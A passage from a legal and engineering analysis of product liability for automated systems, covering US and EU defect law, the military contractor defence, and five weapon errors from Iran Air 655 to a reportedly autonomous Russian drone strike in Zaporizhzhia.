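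The *Restatement* compares one design with another, so the company could not justify leaving out the scanner by showing that its forklifts hit fewer people than human drivers do. Suppose human drivers would injure ten people a year in these warehouses, the driverless forklifts injure four, and the scanner would prevent three of those four injuries. The company then has a good argument for selling driverless forklifts, but not for selling them without the scanner. The comparison with human drivers does matter to policy, because if damages were so high that warehouses went back to human drivers, six more people a year would be hurt. That is a reason to limit what manufacturers pay, or to judge them by their overall safety record.

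What the company could have foreseen also matters. It could easily have predicted that someone in unusual clothing would eventually walk into a warehouse, and that is likely to be enough, even though it probably didn't predict this particular coat.

### What an ordinary consumer would expect

Under the older, rival test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. California lets an injured person use either approach. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, described the two in *Cobos v. Ray-Go Wagner, Inc* (1994) as "consumer expectations and weighing benefits against risks". Under the second approach, once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

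The visitor might prefer the consumer test because she wouldn't have to design a better forklift. If a forklift is sold as able to detect people, most people would expect it to stop for a woman standing in front of it in good light.

The consumer expectations test works less well when nobody has a clear expectation. Few people could say how often a forklift's camera should miss someone half hidden behind a shelf. California courts therefore reserve the test for accidents that jurors can judge from everyday experience, and a company would argue that a trained detector is too technical for that. The company's brochure could matter a great deal, because a buyer who reads that the forklift "sees everyone" will expect more than one who reads that it misses two people in 10,000.

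These tests have confused lawyers for a long time. Michael Green recalls in *The Unappreciated Congruity of the Second and Third Torts Restatements* that when he first taught the subject in 1980, the California Supreme Court's refusal to say more about what a defect was baffled him.

### Inferring a defect from the accident

Sometimes a product burns or breaks up, and nobody can find out what was wrong with it. Under the malfunction doctrine (section 3 of the *Restatement*), a court may still infer that the product was defective when sold. The accident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect, and it must not have resulted solely from other causes. If a new kettle explodes the first time someone boils water in it, the owner doesn't need to identify the specific defect.

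The inference is strong for kettles because sound kettles almost never explode, but it is weaker for detectors because sound ones sometimes miss. Suppose a sound forklift fails to detect one person in 10,000, while one forklift in 100 leaves the factory with a bad camera and misses one person in 100. In a million encounters, spread evenly over all the forklifts, the sound ones would miss 99 people and the bad ones would miss 100. A court that knew only that a forklift had missed someone would therefore put the probability of a bad camera at about 50 percent. If only one forklift in 1,000 had a bad camera, the probability would fall to about 9 percent.

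Tests have shown that every forklift misses the silver coat, so a court cannot infer that this one was badly made. But the *Restatement*'s commentary allows a court to infer a manufacturing or design defect when a product fails to perform its "manifestly intended function". The visitor could argue that a machine built to stop for people plainly failed to do so. The company would answer that its function was to stop for nearly everyone, and that it did. If the judge agrees with the company, the visitor still has to propose an alternative design.

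### The new European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (9 December in the original text, before a correction in May 2026). Older products stay under the old rules, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update after that date may bring one under the directive. A forklift from 2024 could therefore come under the directive when it gets a new detection program.

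Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are "entitled to expect", or less safe than the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the product's ability to keep learning after sale, and any recall. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, they must also consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. This would help someone suing over a safety sensor. It might help less in a suit over the forklift, whose main purpose is to move pallets, unless the detector counts as a separate component.

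The visitor would not have to prove that a better design existed. She also couldn't win just by showing that next year's program recognises silver coats, because a better product does not by itself make the forklift defective. She could still use that program as evidence of what people were entitled to expect.

She would have to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but several presumptions could help her. A court must presume a defect if she shows that an "obvious malfunction" during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances caused the damage. The directive doesn't define "malfunction". If it means a departure from the manufacturer's specification, the company can answer that the program ran as built. It could also mean an evident failure to do what the machine is for, and hitting a person in plain view would seem to qualify. The second reading makes more sense, because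 an injured person can see what a machine did but usually can't see its specification. Even then, the company could argue that missing one rare coat isn't an obvious malfunction.

A court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. If she makes a plausible case, the company must disclose relevant evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product is defective. In a case about a trained detector, this evidence could include the test results for people in unusual clothing, which she could hardly get otherwise. The company can rebut all of these presumptions.

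It can also escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time would not have allowed anyone to discover the defect. Countries may depart from this defence, and Finland will continue to exclude it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The defence would probably not help much with the silver coat, because a single test with such a coat would have exposed the problem.

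All 27 member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith, a law firm, found many of them behind with less than four months to go:

| Progress | Member states |
|---|---|
| Completed (3) | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared (12) | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
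| First steps taken (7) | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress (5) | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Some of these countries have since made progress. Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November, but *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that the government had still not put a bill before parliament. Delay matters because a directive binds governments but doesn't by itself create duties for private companies. Without a new law, an injured person would have to rely on the old rules, which judges should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

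The new national laws may also differ, although the directive is meant to prevent that. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumption easier to obtain there.

The European Commission had also proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left and argues for a new attempt. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that Parliament's centrist groups disagree about reviving such rules. A Green member who supported stricter liability said that people never call a phone charger innovative when it explodes in their house.

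### Boyle and the government contractor defence

In American lawsuits over weapons, whether the plaintiff claims a design defect or a manufacturing defect can decide the case before anyone examines the weapon. The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off Virginia in 1983 but drowned because he could not get out of the helicopter. His father sued United Technologies, whose Sikorsky division had built it. He argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water, and because other equipment obstructed its handle. He also claimed that Sikorsky had badly repaired part of the flight control system. A jury awarded him $725,000.

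An appeals court overturned the award. It found no proof that Sikorsky, rather than the Navy, had done the faulty repair work, and it held that a defence for military contractors barred the claim about the hatch. The Supreme Court accepted the defence by five votes to four, though it sent the case back because it wasn't clear whether the appeals court had taken over the jury's job of deciding the facts. A contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if

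1. the government approved "reasonably precise specifications",
2. the equipment conformed to them, and
3. the contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't.

Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned for the majority that choosing a military design involves trade-offs, including one between safety and combat effectiveness. Congress had kept the government immune from suits over such discretionary decisions. If families could sue the contractor instead, juries would second-guess the same decisions, and contractors would charge the government more to cover the cost. The third condition is meant to keep contractors from gaining by hiding what they know.

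Justice William Brennan objected that the government's approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp" by an official who hadn't noticed the defect. He also objected that the Court had created the defence itself after Congress had repeatedly declined to. *Boyle as Constitutional Preemption* (2025) notes that many critics have found the decision hard to reconcile with Scalia's usual distrust of judge-made law.

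The defence does not apply when the manufacturer can obey both the contract and state law. Scalia gave the example of a government order for an air conditioner that specifies the cooling capacity but not how to build it. State law could still require the manufacturer to add a safety feature. The defence also generally does not cover a stock helicopter that an official orders by model number.

If the Army specifies that a weapon's trained detector must find 95 percent of enemy tanks but leaves the choice of training pictures to the contractor, a claim that the pictures were badly chosen resembles the claim about the air conditioner. If Army engineers reviewed the pictures and approved the threshold, the contractor has a much stronger defence. Since a specification can permit some errors, a single wrongful strike wouldn't show that the second condition was unmet.

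Manufacturing claims have a better chance because a badly made product doesn't conform to the approved design. In *Bailey v. McDonnell Douglas Corp*, the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the design claim under the contractor defence but sent the manufacturing claim, about defective metal, back to the trial court. It isn't easy to prove that equipment failed to conform, though. In a 2019 ruling on an Osprey aircraft crash, published by FindLaw, an appeals court accepted the government's certificate of conformity as sufficient evidence. The court gave no weight to the family's evidence of poor test results for the same type of engine filter, because the results came from a different unit under experimental conditions.

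### The Maverick and Aegis lawsuits

On 29 January 1991, during the Gulf War, an American A-10 aircraft fired a Maverick guided missile that hit a US Marine Corps armoured vehicle near the border between Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. The families of six dead Marines sued the missile's manufacturer, Hughes Aircraft, for negligence and for strict liability over a manufacturing defect that they said had sent the missile off course. In *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co* (1993), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California described this as an attempt to plead around *Boyle* and dismissed the case on three alternative grounds.

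First, the judge extended *Boyle* to manufacturing claims about advanced weapons with no civilian equivalent, and to claims arising from combat. To prove what caused the deaths, the families would have had to expose the missile's design. The government might also have told Hughes to save time or money in production, so a claim about workmanship could become a challenge to a government decision. Second, the government had invoked its privilege to keep military secrets out of court. Without secret information, Hughes couldn't have defended itself by blaming the pilot, the Marines' position or the missile's design. Third, the judge considered the conduct of the battle a political question for the president and Congress.

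The families had little evidence that the missile was badly made, but the government held a recovered part of it, and a former Hughes manager stated that the part's serial number could help trace how the missile had been made. The judge replied that the missile's manufacturing history would mean nothing without the secret design.

The judge also noted that Maverick missiles hit their targets 90 percent of the time, and found it plausible that the government had approved the defect that killed the Marines. That inference is weak, because a missile can miss due to cloud, pilot error or a badly made part, and a 90 percent hit rate doesn't show that anyone approved any particular cause. But the remark shows how a contractor could use an accepted error rate to turn a manufacturing claim into a design claim, which *Boyle* would bar.

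The plaintiffs in *Koohi v. United States* were relatives of people who died on Iran Air flight 655, which the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down in 1988 after its crew mistook the airliner for a fighter. They sued the government for operating the ship negligently, and several companies for design defects in Aegis, the ship's computerised air defence system. A court in an earlier lawsuit over the same flight, *Nejad v. United States*, had treated such claims as political questions. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in 1992 and held that courts can decide claims for damages over military operations.

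The relatives still lost. Congress has kept the government immune from claims over "combatant activities" in time of war, and the judges held that this immunity applies however careless the act was and whether the missiles are "smart" or dumb. They held that the same exception barred the claims against the manufacturers. The court in *Bentzlin* later quoted their reasoning that neither the government nor its contractors owe a duty of reasonable care to people "against whom force is directed" in authorised military action. Without a duty of care, the quality of Aegis's design made no difference, and the judges never decided whether it was good. A manufacturing claim would presumably have failed for the same reason.

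Both rulings look less secure since the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). In 2016, a suicide bomber who worked under the contractor Fluor attacked Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan and severely injured Winston Hencely, an American soldier. An Army investigation found that Fluor had failed to supervise the man as required. The Court voted six to three to let Hencely's lawsuit continue. The majority explained that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government told it to do what the lawsuit is about, and that being in a war zone doesn't create blanket protection.

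The majority in *Hencely* didn't mention *Koohi* or *Bentzlin*, so their status is uncertain. The first ground in *Bentzlin* now seems hard to defend where a contractor built a missile badly, because the government doesn't order bad workmanship. But the state secrets privilege could still end the same case. The companies that built Aegis would be in a stronger position than Hughes if the Navy had approved the features the relatives complained about. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, warned that contractors will defend themselves by blaming the military, and that juries will then judge commanders' decisions.

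### Do victims of autonomous weapons have a remedy?

*Mind the Gap* (2015), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, argues that product liability would give victims of autonomous weapons almost no chance of compensation. US law protects both the military and its contractors. Even without that protection, victims, who often would have little money and live in another country, would have to prove a defect in a very complicated machine. *Mind the Gap* also argues that damages would not condemn the wrong as a criminal conviction does, so a fund that compensated victims without finding fault would still leave nobody accountable.

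Manufacturers do have this immunity, but it also covers weapons that people fire. In both *Bentzlin* and *Koohi*, people decided to fire, and the families still got nothing from the manufacturers. Banning autonomous weapons would therefore leave manufacturers of ordinary missiles immune. Human Rights Watch can answer that someone chose an ordinary missile's target and might face trial, so a failed lawsuit matters more when nobody chose the target. This answer depends on whether commanders who deploy autonomous weapons can be held responsible for what the weapons attack.

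The problem of proof may also be smaller than it was in 1991. A weapon that selects targets with software can record what its sensors detected and how it scored each object, and engineers can replay the recording on an identical unit. That would be far better evidence than a serial number in a photograph. But the government could withhold the recording from an American court as a military secret, and a weapon that destroys itself on impact might leave no recording unless it had transmitted one.

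Congress could also change the law to let victims sue contractors, or set up a fund that compensates victims without requiring proof of a defect. A fund would not satisfy the demand for accountability, but a family that needs money for medical treatment may reasonably care more about being paid than about who is blamed. One state could also bring a claim against another, but only if its government is willing.

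The European product liability directive does not list weapons among its exclusions, but a court applying it would have to decide what safety a civilian near a battlefield is entitled to expect from a machine built to kill. The directive also covers only products supplied or put into service in the European Union, so it would probably not cover claims by people hit by a drone that a French company built and sold only to an army outside Europe.

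## Five weapon errors classified as engineering faults

The Ninth Circuit dismissed the *Koohi* lawsuit over Iran Air flight 655 without deciding whether the Aegis system was well designed. Military investigators can examine that question directly because they don't first have to settle who owed a duty to whom. But armed forces often investigate themselves, and they keep much of the evidence secret.

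### Failure and unintended engagement in US policy

The main US policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines a failure as an actual or perceived loss of intended function, or an "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed". Its list of possible causes includes malfunctions, human error, coding errors, faulty interaction between people and machines, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield".

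Failure under the directive is much broader than malfunction in the engineering sense. A missile has failed if an enemy decoy diverts it, even if its parts and software are all in order. A weapon has also failed if its trained operator presses the wrong button.

An "unintended engagement" is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. It includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A missile that fails to launch is not an unintended engagement.

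The definition is ambiguous when a person misidentifies the target. A captain who mistakes an airliner on radar for a fighter and orders an attack intends to hit the radar contact, but not an airliner. The second description is better, because otherwise almost no human misidentification would count as an unintended engagement.

The directive asks designers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, rather than eliminate them entirely. It leaves officials to set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. It also exempts some weapons from its special senior review, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment, such as incoming missiles, and not people. Aegis and Patriot, the American systems in the cases below, provide this kind of defense.

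In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) similarly defines failure as a loss of effective control, in which the system no longer behaves as its operator intends. Scharre argues that the damage a failing system can do depends on how dangerous its task is and how long it runs before someone can correct it. A person who must approve each attack can stop after the first bad one, while a person who only supervises needs time to notice that something is wrong.

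The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days of 5 June 2026 and annual reviews after that. In July, Just Security argued for clearer definitions rather than a complete rewrite. The deadline passed in early September, but no revised text appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 definitions remain the ones to use.

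They are used here only for comparison, because the two American cases took place before the first version of the directive in 2012 and the other three weapons belonged to South Africa, Iran and Russia. Only the Russian drone was, by most accounts, fully autonomous.

### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. About seven minutes after takeoff, Vincennes fired two missiles that destroyed it and killed all 290 people on board.

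Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Its findings contradicted what Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had first told the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* set the two accounts side by side:

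| | First statement | Inquiry's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | More than 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
| Height | 7,000 to 9,000 feet and diving | 10,000 feet and climbing |
| Route | Outside its normal air corridor | Inside the corridor |

The ship's radar had tracked the airliner correctly, but the information was wrong by the time it reached the captain. There are two explanations for how this happened.

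One involves the numbers Aegis gave the objects it tracked. Vincennes first tracked the airliner as 4474, while a nearby US frigate, the Sides, tracked it as 4131. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that the computer matched the two tracks and kept the frigate's number. The computer then gave 4474 to a US Navy jet elsewhere over the Gulf. When Captain Will Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, he was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet. That speed is about 518 mph, so Crowe's first statement may have described the wrong aircraft too. The airliner was flying at about 360 knots, or 414 mph.

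The other explanation is human error. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported from leaks that sailors under the pressure of combat had misread the radar data and passed on faulty information. Fogarty's team thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led some of them to distort what they saw. The team also examined a report that the airliner was transmitting a military identification code. An operator had probably left the identification equipment aimed at the airfield after the airliner had flown on, so that it picked up a military aircraft there.

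Even on this second explanation, the equipment made the mistakes easier to make. The large screens in front of the captain didn't show altitude. An operator had to read it as a number on a small separate display, then compare successive readings to work out whether the aircraft was climbing. Operators had to do this in a dark room during a gun battle, where someone would eventually get it wrong.

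Captain David Carlson of the Sides correctly concluded that the aircraft was an airliner, because he saw it climbing steadily on radar and saw no electronic emissions typical of an F-14. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he kept this to himself because he assumed that Aegis had better information. The two ships' separate sensors should have provided enough redundancy to catch the error, but this safeguard failed because Carlson trusted the more advanced machine.

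Rogers's decision rule also mattered. Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* quotes Crowe as saying that Rogers never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft had not come to join the fight. The captain would therefore fire unless he had proof that the aircraft was harmless, which is a low threshold for attack. He had reason to be cautious, because an Iraqi jet had hit the US frigate Stark with missiles the year before and killed 37 sailors. But good data matters even more when the threshold is low, because an airliner's remaining protection is that someone correctly reports what it is doing.

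The Pentagon disciplined nobody. The Los Angeles Times article *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci and Crowe denied that the crew had been negligent and put much of the blame on Iran. Carlucci expected the Navy to give Aegis operators psychological tests. He also expected it to modify the displays, which implies that the design contributed.

This was a systematic failure in how the ship presented information to its crew, because the radar worked and another crew with the same screens and reused track numbers could have made the same mistake. The crew of the Sides did better, but they had different equipment and were not in the gun battle, so their success doesn't prove that the Vincennes crew was unusually careless.

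### Two aircraft shot down by Patriots

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft within eleven days. The Patriot system had classified each aircraft as an enemy missile. FlightGlobal dates the loss of a British Tornado to 22 March and the loss of a US Navy F/A-18 to 2 April. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) names the dead as Kevin Main and David Williams, the Tornado's crew, and Nathan White, the F/A-18's pilot.

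The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the British accident summary quoted in The Register (2004), the Patriot unit wrongly identified it as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A Patriot crew that sees such a missile coming has to assume that its own unit is the target.

The system made this classification by comparing the object's flight path with a set of criteria. According to the British summary, these criteria were broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles used worldwide rather than only those Iraq might have had. An aircraft descending to land could meet them. The battery then sent the object a signal requesting identification and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired.

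Two governments explained the missing reply differently. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command blamed a faulty transponder on the Tornado. It found that the crew that fired had acted in perceived self-defence and followed existing procedures. This explanation makes the accident sound like a random hardware failure that a spare transponder would have prevented.

The British investigators also suspected the Tornado's equipment, but they found more problems on the ground. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could contact headquarters only through another battery. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler identification mode that might have revealed the Tornado as friendly. According to The Register, the British minister described the troops as inexperienced and "heavily reliant on technology to make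 decisions".

The transponder is only part of the explanation, because a missing reply is weak evidence of an enemy. A missile doesn't answer the signal, but neither does a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Such breakdowns were also to be expected. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* quotes the task force's complaint that the identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises and that nobody had produced "a robust fix". A system has a dangerous design if one component often fails and the rest of the system treats no reply as grounds for an attack, even though each breakdown is random.

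The transponder explanation doesn't apply to the F/A-18. In *Army of None*, a later book on autonomous weapons, Scharre writes that the Patriots detected a ballistic missile that didn't exist, possibly because the radars of nearby batteries interfered with each other. A commander ordered the crew to bring the launchers from standby to ready. The system was in automatic firing mode, so making the launchers ready was enough to fire the missiles. If this account is right, the commander caused the launch unintentionally while preparing for an attack.

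Between the two losses, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar after the battery had targeted the aircraft, FlightGlobal reports. The pilot, too, had only a sensor warning to act on and little time to check it.

The base rate helps explain why a system good at stopping missiles was dangerous to friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board counted nine ballistic missile attacks and about 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,500 flights per missile. If Patriot units had mistaken only one flight in 20,000 for a missile, they would still have produced about two false alarms over the war, and nearly a fifth of the eleven objects identified as missiles would have been friendly aircraft. This is only a rough illustration, because not every flight came within range of a Patriot. But even a very low error rate per aircraft can kill people when friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles.

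Automatic operation made sense against ballistic missiles, because a volley leaves little time for discussion, and the Patriot's failure to fire at Dhahran in 1991 had shown how much harm a miss could do. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing, according to which Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles "over the past 12 years", roughly since the Gulf War, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of all aircraft had weakened. By preparing so hard to avoid another miss, the Army seems to have made false alarms more likely.

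According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board's task force concluded that the systems had too much autonomy and that troops should have played a greater role in choosing targets. The Board also found that the Patriot radar and other sensors couldn't combine their data. For example, an airborne radar that had followed the Tornado from Iraq could have shown that the aircraft was too slow and had flown too far to be a missile.

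More human control would have helped only if the people had information of their own. The crew that shot down the Tornado did decide to fire, but all their information came from the system they were supposed to check. Scharre's time limit also applies, since a minute is little time to discover that a computer's confident classification is wrong.

The criteria were an insufficiency of specification because a landing aircraft could satisfy them. The false missile track was a performance insufficiency or a software fault, depending on how it arose. The launcher mode was a design trap, like the displays on the Vincennes. The Tornado's transponder probably broke, but that is the least useful cause to focus on because other transponders will break too.

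### The anti-aircraft gun at Lohatlha

On 12 October 2007 a 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured others during an exercise at the army's training centre at Lohatlha, in the Northern Cape. The gun, a twin-barrelled Oerlikon GDF-005, swung round while firing and hit soldiers at neighbouring guns.

A radar and computer can aim the gun automatically, so journalists soon suspected the software. Some called it a robot cannon. Richard Young, who ran a South African defence electronics company, told a reporter that he couldn't believe the fault was purely mechanical. The story still appears in lists of people killed by robots or artificial intelligence.

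Mosiuoa Lekota, the defence minister, announced in early 2008 that the military's board of inquiry had instead found that a small spring pin in the mechanism that turned the gun had sheared. The crew was reportedly working the gun by hand, without computer control. If so, no sensor had reported a target and no program had chosen one when the gun hit the soldiers.

On this account, it was a random hardware failure, the only clear example among the five cases. With a sound pin, a gun in the same position with the same crew would have kept firing at the practice target. It was also a failure in Scharre's sense, because the weapon stopped doing what its operators intended and they had only about a second to correct it, which was not enough.

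The design may still be partly at fault. If a pin of that size regularly shears under normal firing loads, other guns will lose theirs too, and the failure is systematic. The public record has few technical details, so it's hard to say how strong the pin should have been.

The lack of a safe state is easier to criticise. A loaded gun should not depend on one small part to keep it from turning towards a row of soldiers. Engineers can fit a solid stop that limits how far the barrels turn, or a switch that cuts off the firing circuit when they leave a safe arc. An army can also place its guns so that none can hit another's crew. With any of these measures working, the same pin could have sheared and done little more than disrupt the exercise. The robot cell at Ionia had a similar weakness, since the line had no way to stop a robot once a person had got past the one barrier that mattered.

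A gun that swings because a gear has come loose looks much the same from outside as one that swings on a computer's command, so early suspicion of the software was understandable, and investigators had to check it. But rewriting the aiming program would have left the same pin in every other gun.

### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defence unit shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 shortly after it took off from Tehran for Kyiv, killing all 176 people on board. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its forces expected retaliation. Iran denied responsibility for three days before it admitted that its Revolutionary Guards had fired two missiles.

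Iran's civil aviation investigators, in their final report of March 2021, traced the chain of events to a mobile Tor missile launcher that its crew had moved during the night. The crew did not realign the system properly afterwards, so its north reference was off by more than 100 degrees. As the airliner climbed northwest after takeoff, the operator saw a target that seemed to be approaching Tehran from the southwest.

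An error of this kind leaves most of the data intact. The radar still measures the right distance, height and speed, but it puts the object in the wrong direction. If an aircraft is 10 kilometres away and the radar is misaligned by 100 degrees, the position on the screen is wrong by

2 × 10 × sin(50°) ≈ 15.3 kilometres.

The aircraft's apparent course shifts by the same angle, so an airliner leaving a known airport on a normal route can look like an aircraft arriving from somewhere else. The screen may show no sign of a fault, because an aircraft flying towards the launcher still appears to approach at its true speed.

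Misalignment was the first of four errors in Iran's account. The operator tried to report the target to a command centre, but the message didn't get through. He then identified the airliner as a threat and fired without the required permission. All four errors had to happen for the aircraft to be hit.

Canada, which lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents, did not accept this as a full explanation. Its Transportation Safety Board considered the sequence plausible, but the Board's chair, Kathy Fox, said Iran had described what happened without explaining why. A separate Canadian forensic team reported in June 2021 that it found no evidence of a premeditated attack. It blamed Iran's civil and military authorities for recklessness and incompetence, and criticised them for leaving the airspace open to airliners on a night when they expected an attack. Ukraine's foreign minister called the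 Iranian report an attempt to hide the true causes.

An Ontario judge went further in May 2021, finding in a lawsuit by victims' families that the missile launches were, on the balance of probabilities, intentional and an act of terrorism. Iran did not defend the case, so he heard evidence from only one side. His finding is hard to reconcile with that of the forensic team, which had access to intelligence that he didn't.

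An accident that gets past several safeguards will involve several errors, and people never hear about the nights when a misaligned radar does no harm. The long chain of coincidences is therefore a weaker reason for doubt than some critics thought. The lack of independent evidence is a better one. International rules give the investigation to the country where an aircraft crashes, so Iran was investigating its own armed forces, and outsiders could not inspect the launcher or question the operator freely.

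If Iran's account is right, the misalignment was a systematic failure in operation. A new launcher moved just as carelessly would have had the same error, and following the procedure would have prevented it. The failure was therefore primarily the users', as it was when the robot owner ignored the lamp's replacement date. The designers might still have done more. A launcher that compared its heading with a second source, and blocked firing if the two disagreed, would have detected the hidden error.

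If the Ontario judge was right, none of this matters much. A launcher that someone aims deliberately at an airliner hasn't failed at all.

### The drone strike in Zaporizhzhia

According to the OECD's incident monitor, a Russian drone selected and hit a gas station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Later reporting gives a more complicated sequence of events. Kramer (2026) provides the fullest account in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*.

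On 6 July a small Molniya drone, which looks like a model aeroplane, approached the station, crashed into a wall and exploded. The shrapnel killed three people, whom The Insider names as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. It reports that the drone had failed to get round a building near the station.

Ukrainian officials and drone experts describe two stages of guidance. Before launch, people programmed the drone to fly to this particular gas station, which it found by comparing the ground below with stored pictures of the terrain. Once it was close, a trained program was supposed to pick the exact object to hit, most likely the propane tanks. Vadym Kushnikov, an expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the drone was "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

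If that is correct, a person chose the gas station and the drone was to choose the tank. This could fit the US definition of an autonomous weapon, because no operator would have selected the individual tank, although the definition is less clear about a weapon that people send to one small site. It is also uncertain whether the program had already picked a tank when the drone hit the wall or the drone was still finding its way.

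Some of the evidence comes from outside the Ukrainian government. Journalists from The New York Times saw the remains of two drones and photographed the small Nvidia computers inside, which Nvidia identified from the pictures as its Jetson Orin model. But according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in their article. The photographs therefore support the claim that Russia was using such computers in Zaporizhzhia, but are only indirect evidence for claims about this drone.

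Finding a computer of this kind in a weapon doesn't prove that the weapon is autonomous. The computer costs a few hundred dollars, and investigators have found it in several types of Russian weapon. Both sides use AI to steer drones in the last moments of flight after a human pilot has picked the target, so a drone with this computer could still have a human choosing what it hits.

The missing antennas are better evidence, because a pilot needs some connection to the drone. Meduza reports that the drone was flying in a group of about six and that none of them transmitted radio signals. But a drone that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The software would distinguish a self-targeting drone from that kind. Ukrainian officials say the computer was unencrypted and its code showed which types of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack. This is the most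 important part of the case for autonomy, and it depends on the word of the officials and the experts who worked with them.

Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) repeated the findings, but it drew on The New York Times, so it is not independent confirmation. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a self-targeting Russian drone killing civilians. She considered the Nvidia computer the best proof that Russia was experimenting with such systems. The account is plausible because the pieces of evidence fit together and Meduza reports that Ukraine had found similar drones before the attack, but one side in the war did all of the forensic work.

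The crash itself was a navigation failure, and its engineering class is unclear. If the drone's camera and program could not recognise a wall in time, the fault was a functional insufficiency. A program trained on simulated tanks might learn to find tanks without learning much about the buildings in front of them. A jammed rudder, a weak battery or a gust of wind could also have caused the crash. If several other drones in the group hit buildings in the same way, the design was probably to blame, whereas a single crash would leave a broken part as a real possibility.

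The choice of target is a separate matter from the navigation failure. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming these drones at pumps and propane tanks at gas stations, as well as at military recruitment centres. If they are right, the people who launched the drone wanted it to explode at a place where civilians buy fuel. Better obstacle avoidance would have fixed the failure, but the drone would then have flown round the building and hit the tanks, and might have killed more people.

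### How the five cases compare

The table gives the Patriot losses separate rows because their causes differed:

| Case | Immediate cause | Engineering class | What would have prevented a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Crew acted on wrong reports about an airliner that the radar tracked correctly | Systematic failure in displays and procedures | Altitude trends on the main screen, and no reuse of track numbers during an engagement |
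| Tornado, 2003 | Patriot classified it as a missile and received no identification signal | Insufficiency of specification, with a probable hardware failure in the aircraft | Narrower criteria, and data from other radars |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Patriot tracked a missile that didn't exist and apparently fired automatically | Functional insufficiency or software fault, with a systematic failure in operation | A separate human order to fire |
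| Lohatlha, 2007 | A pin sheared and the gun swung round | Random hardware failure, with no adequate safe state | A stop or firing cut-out outside the safe arc |
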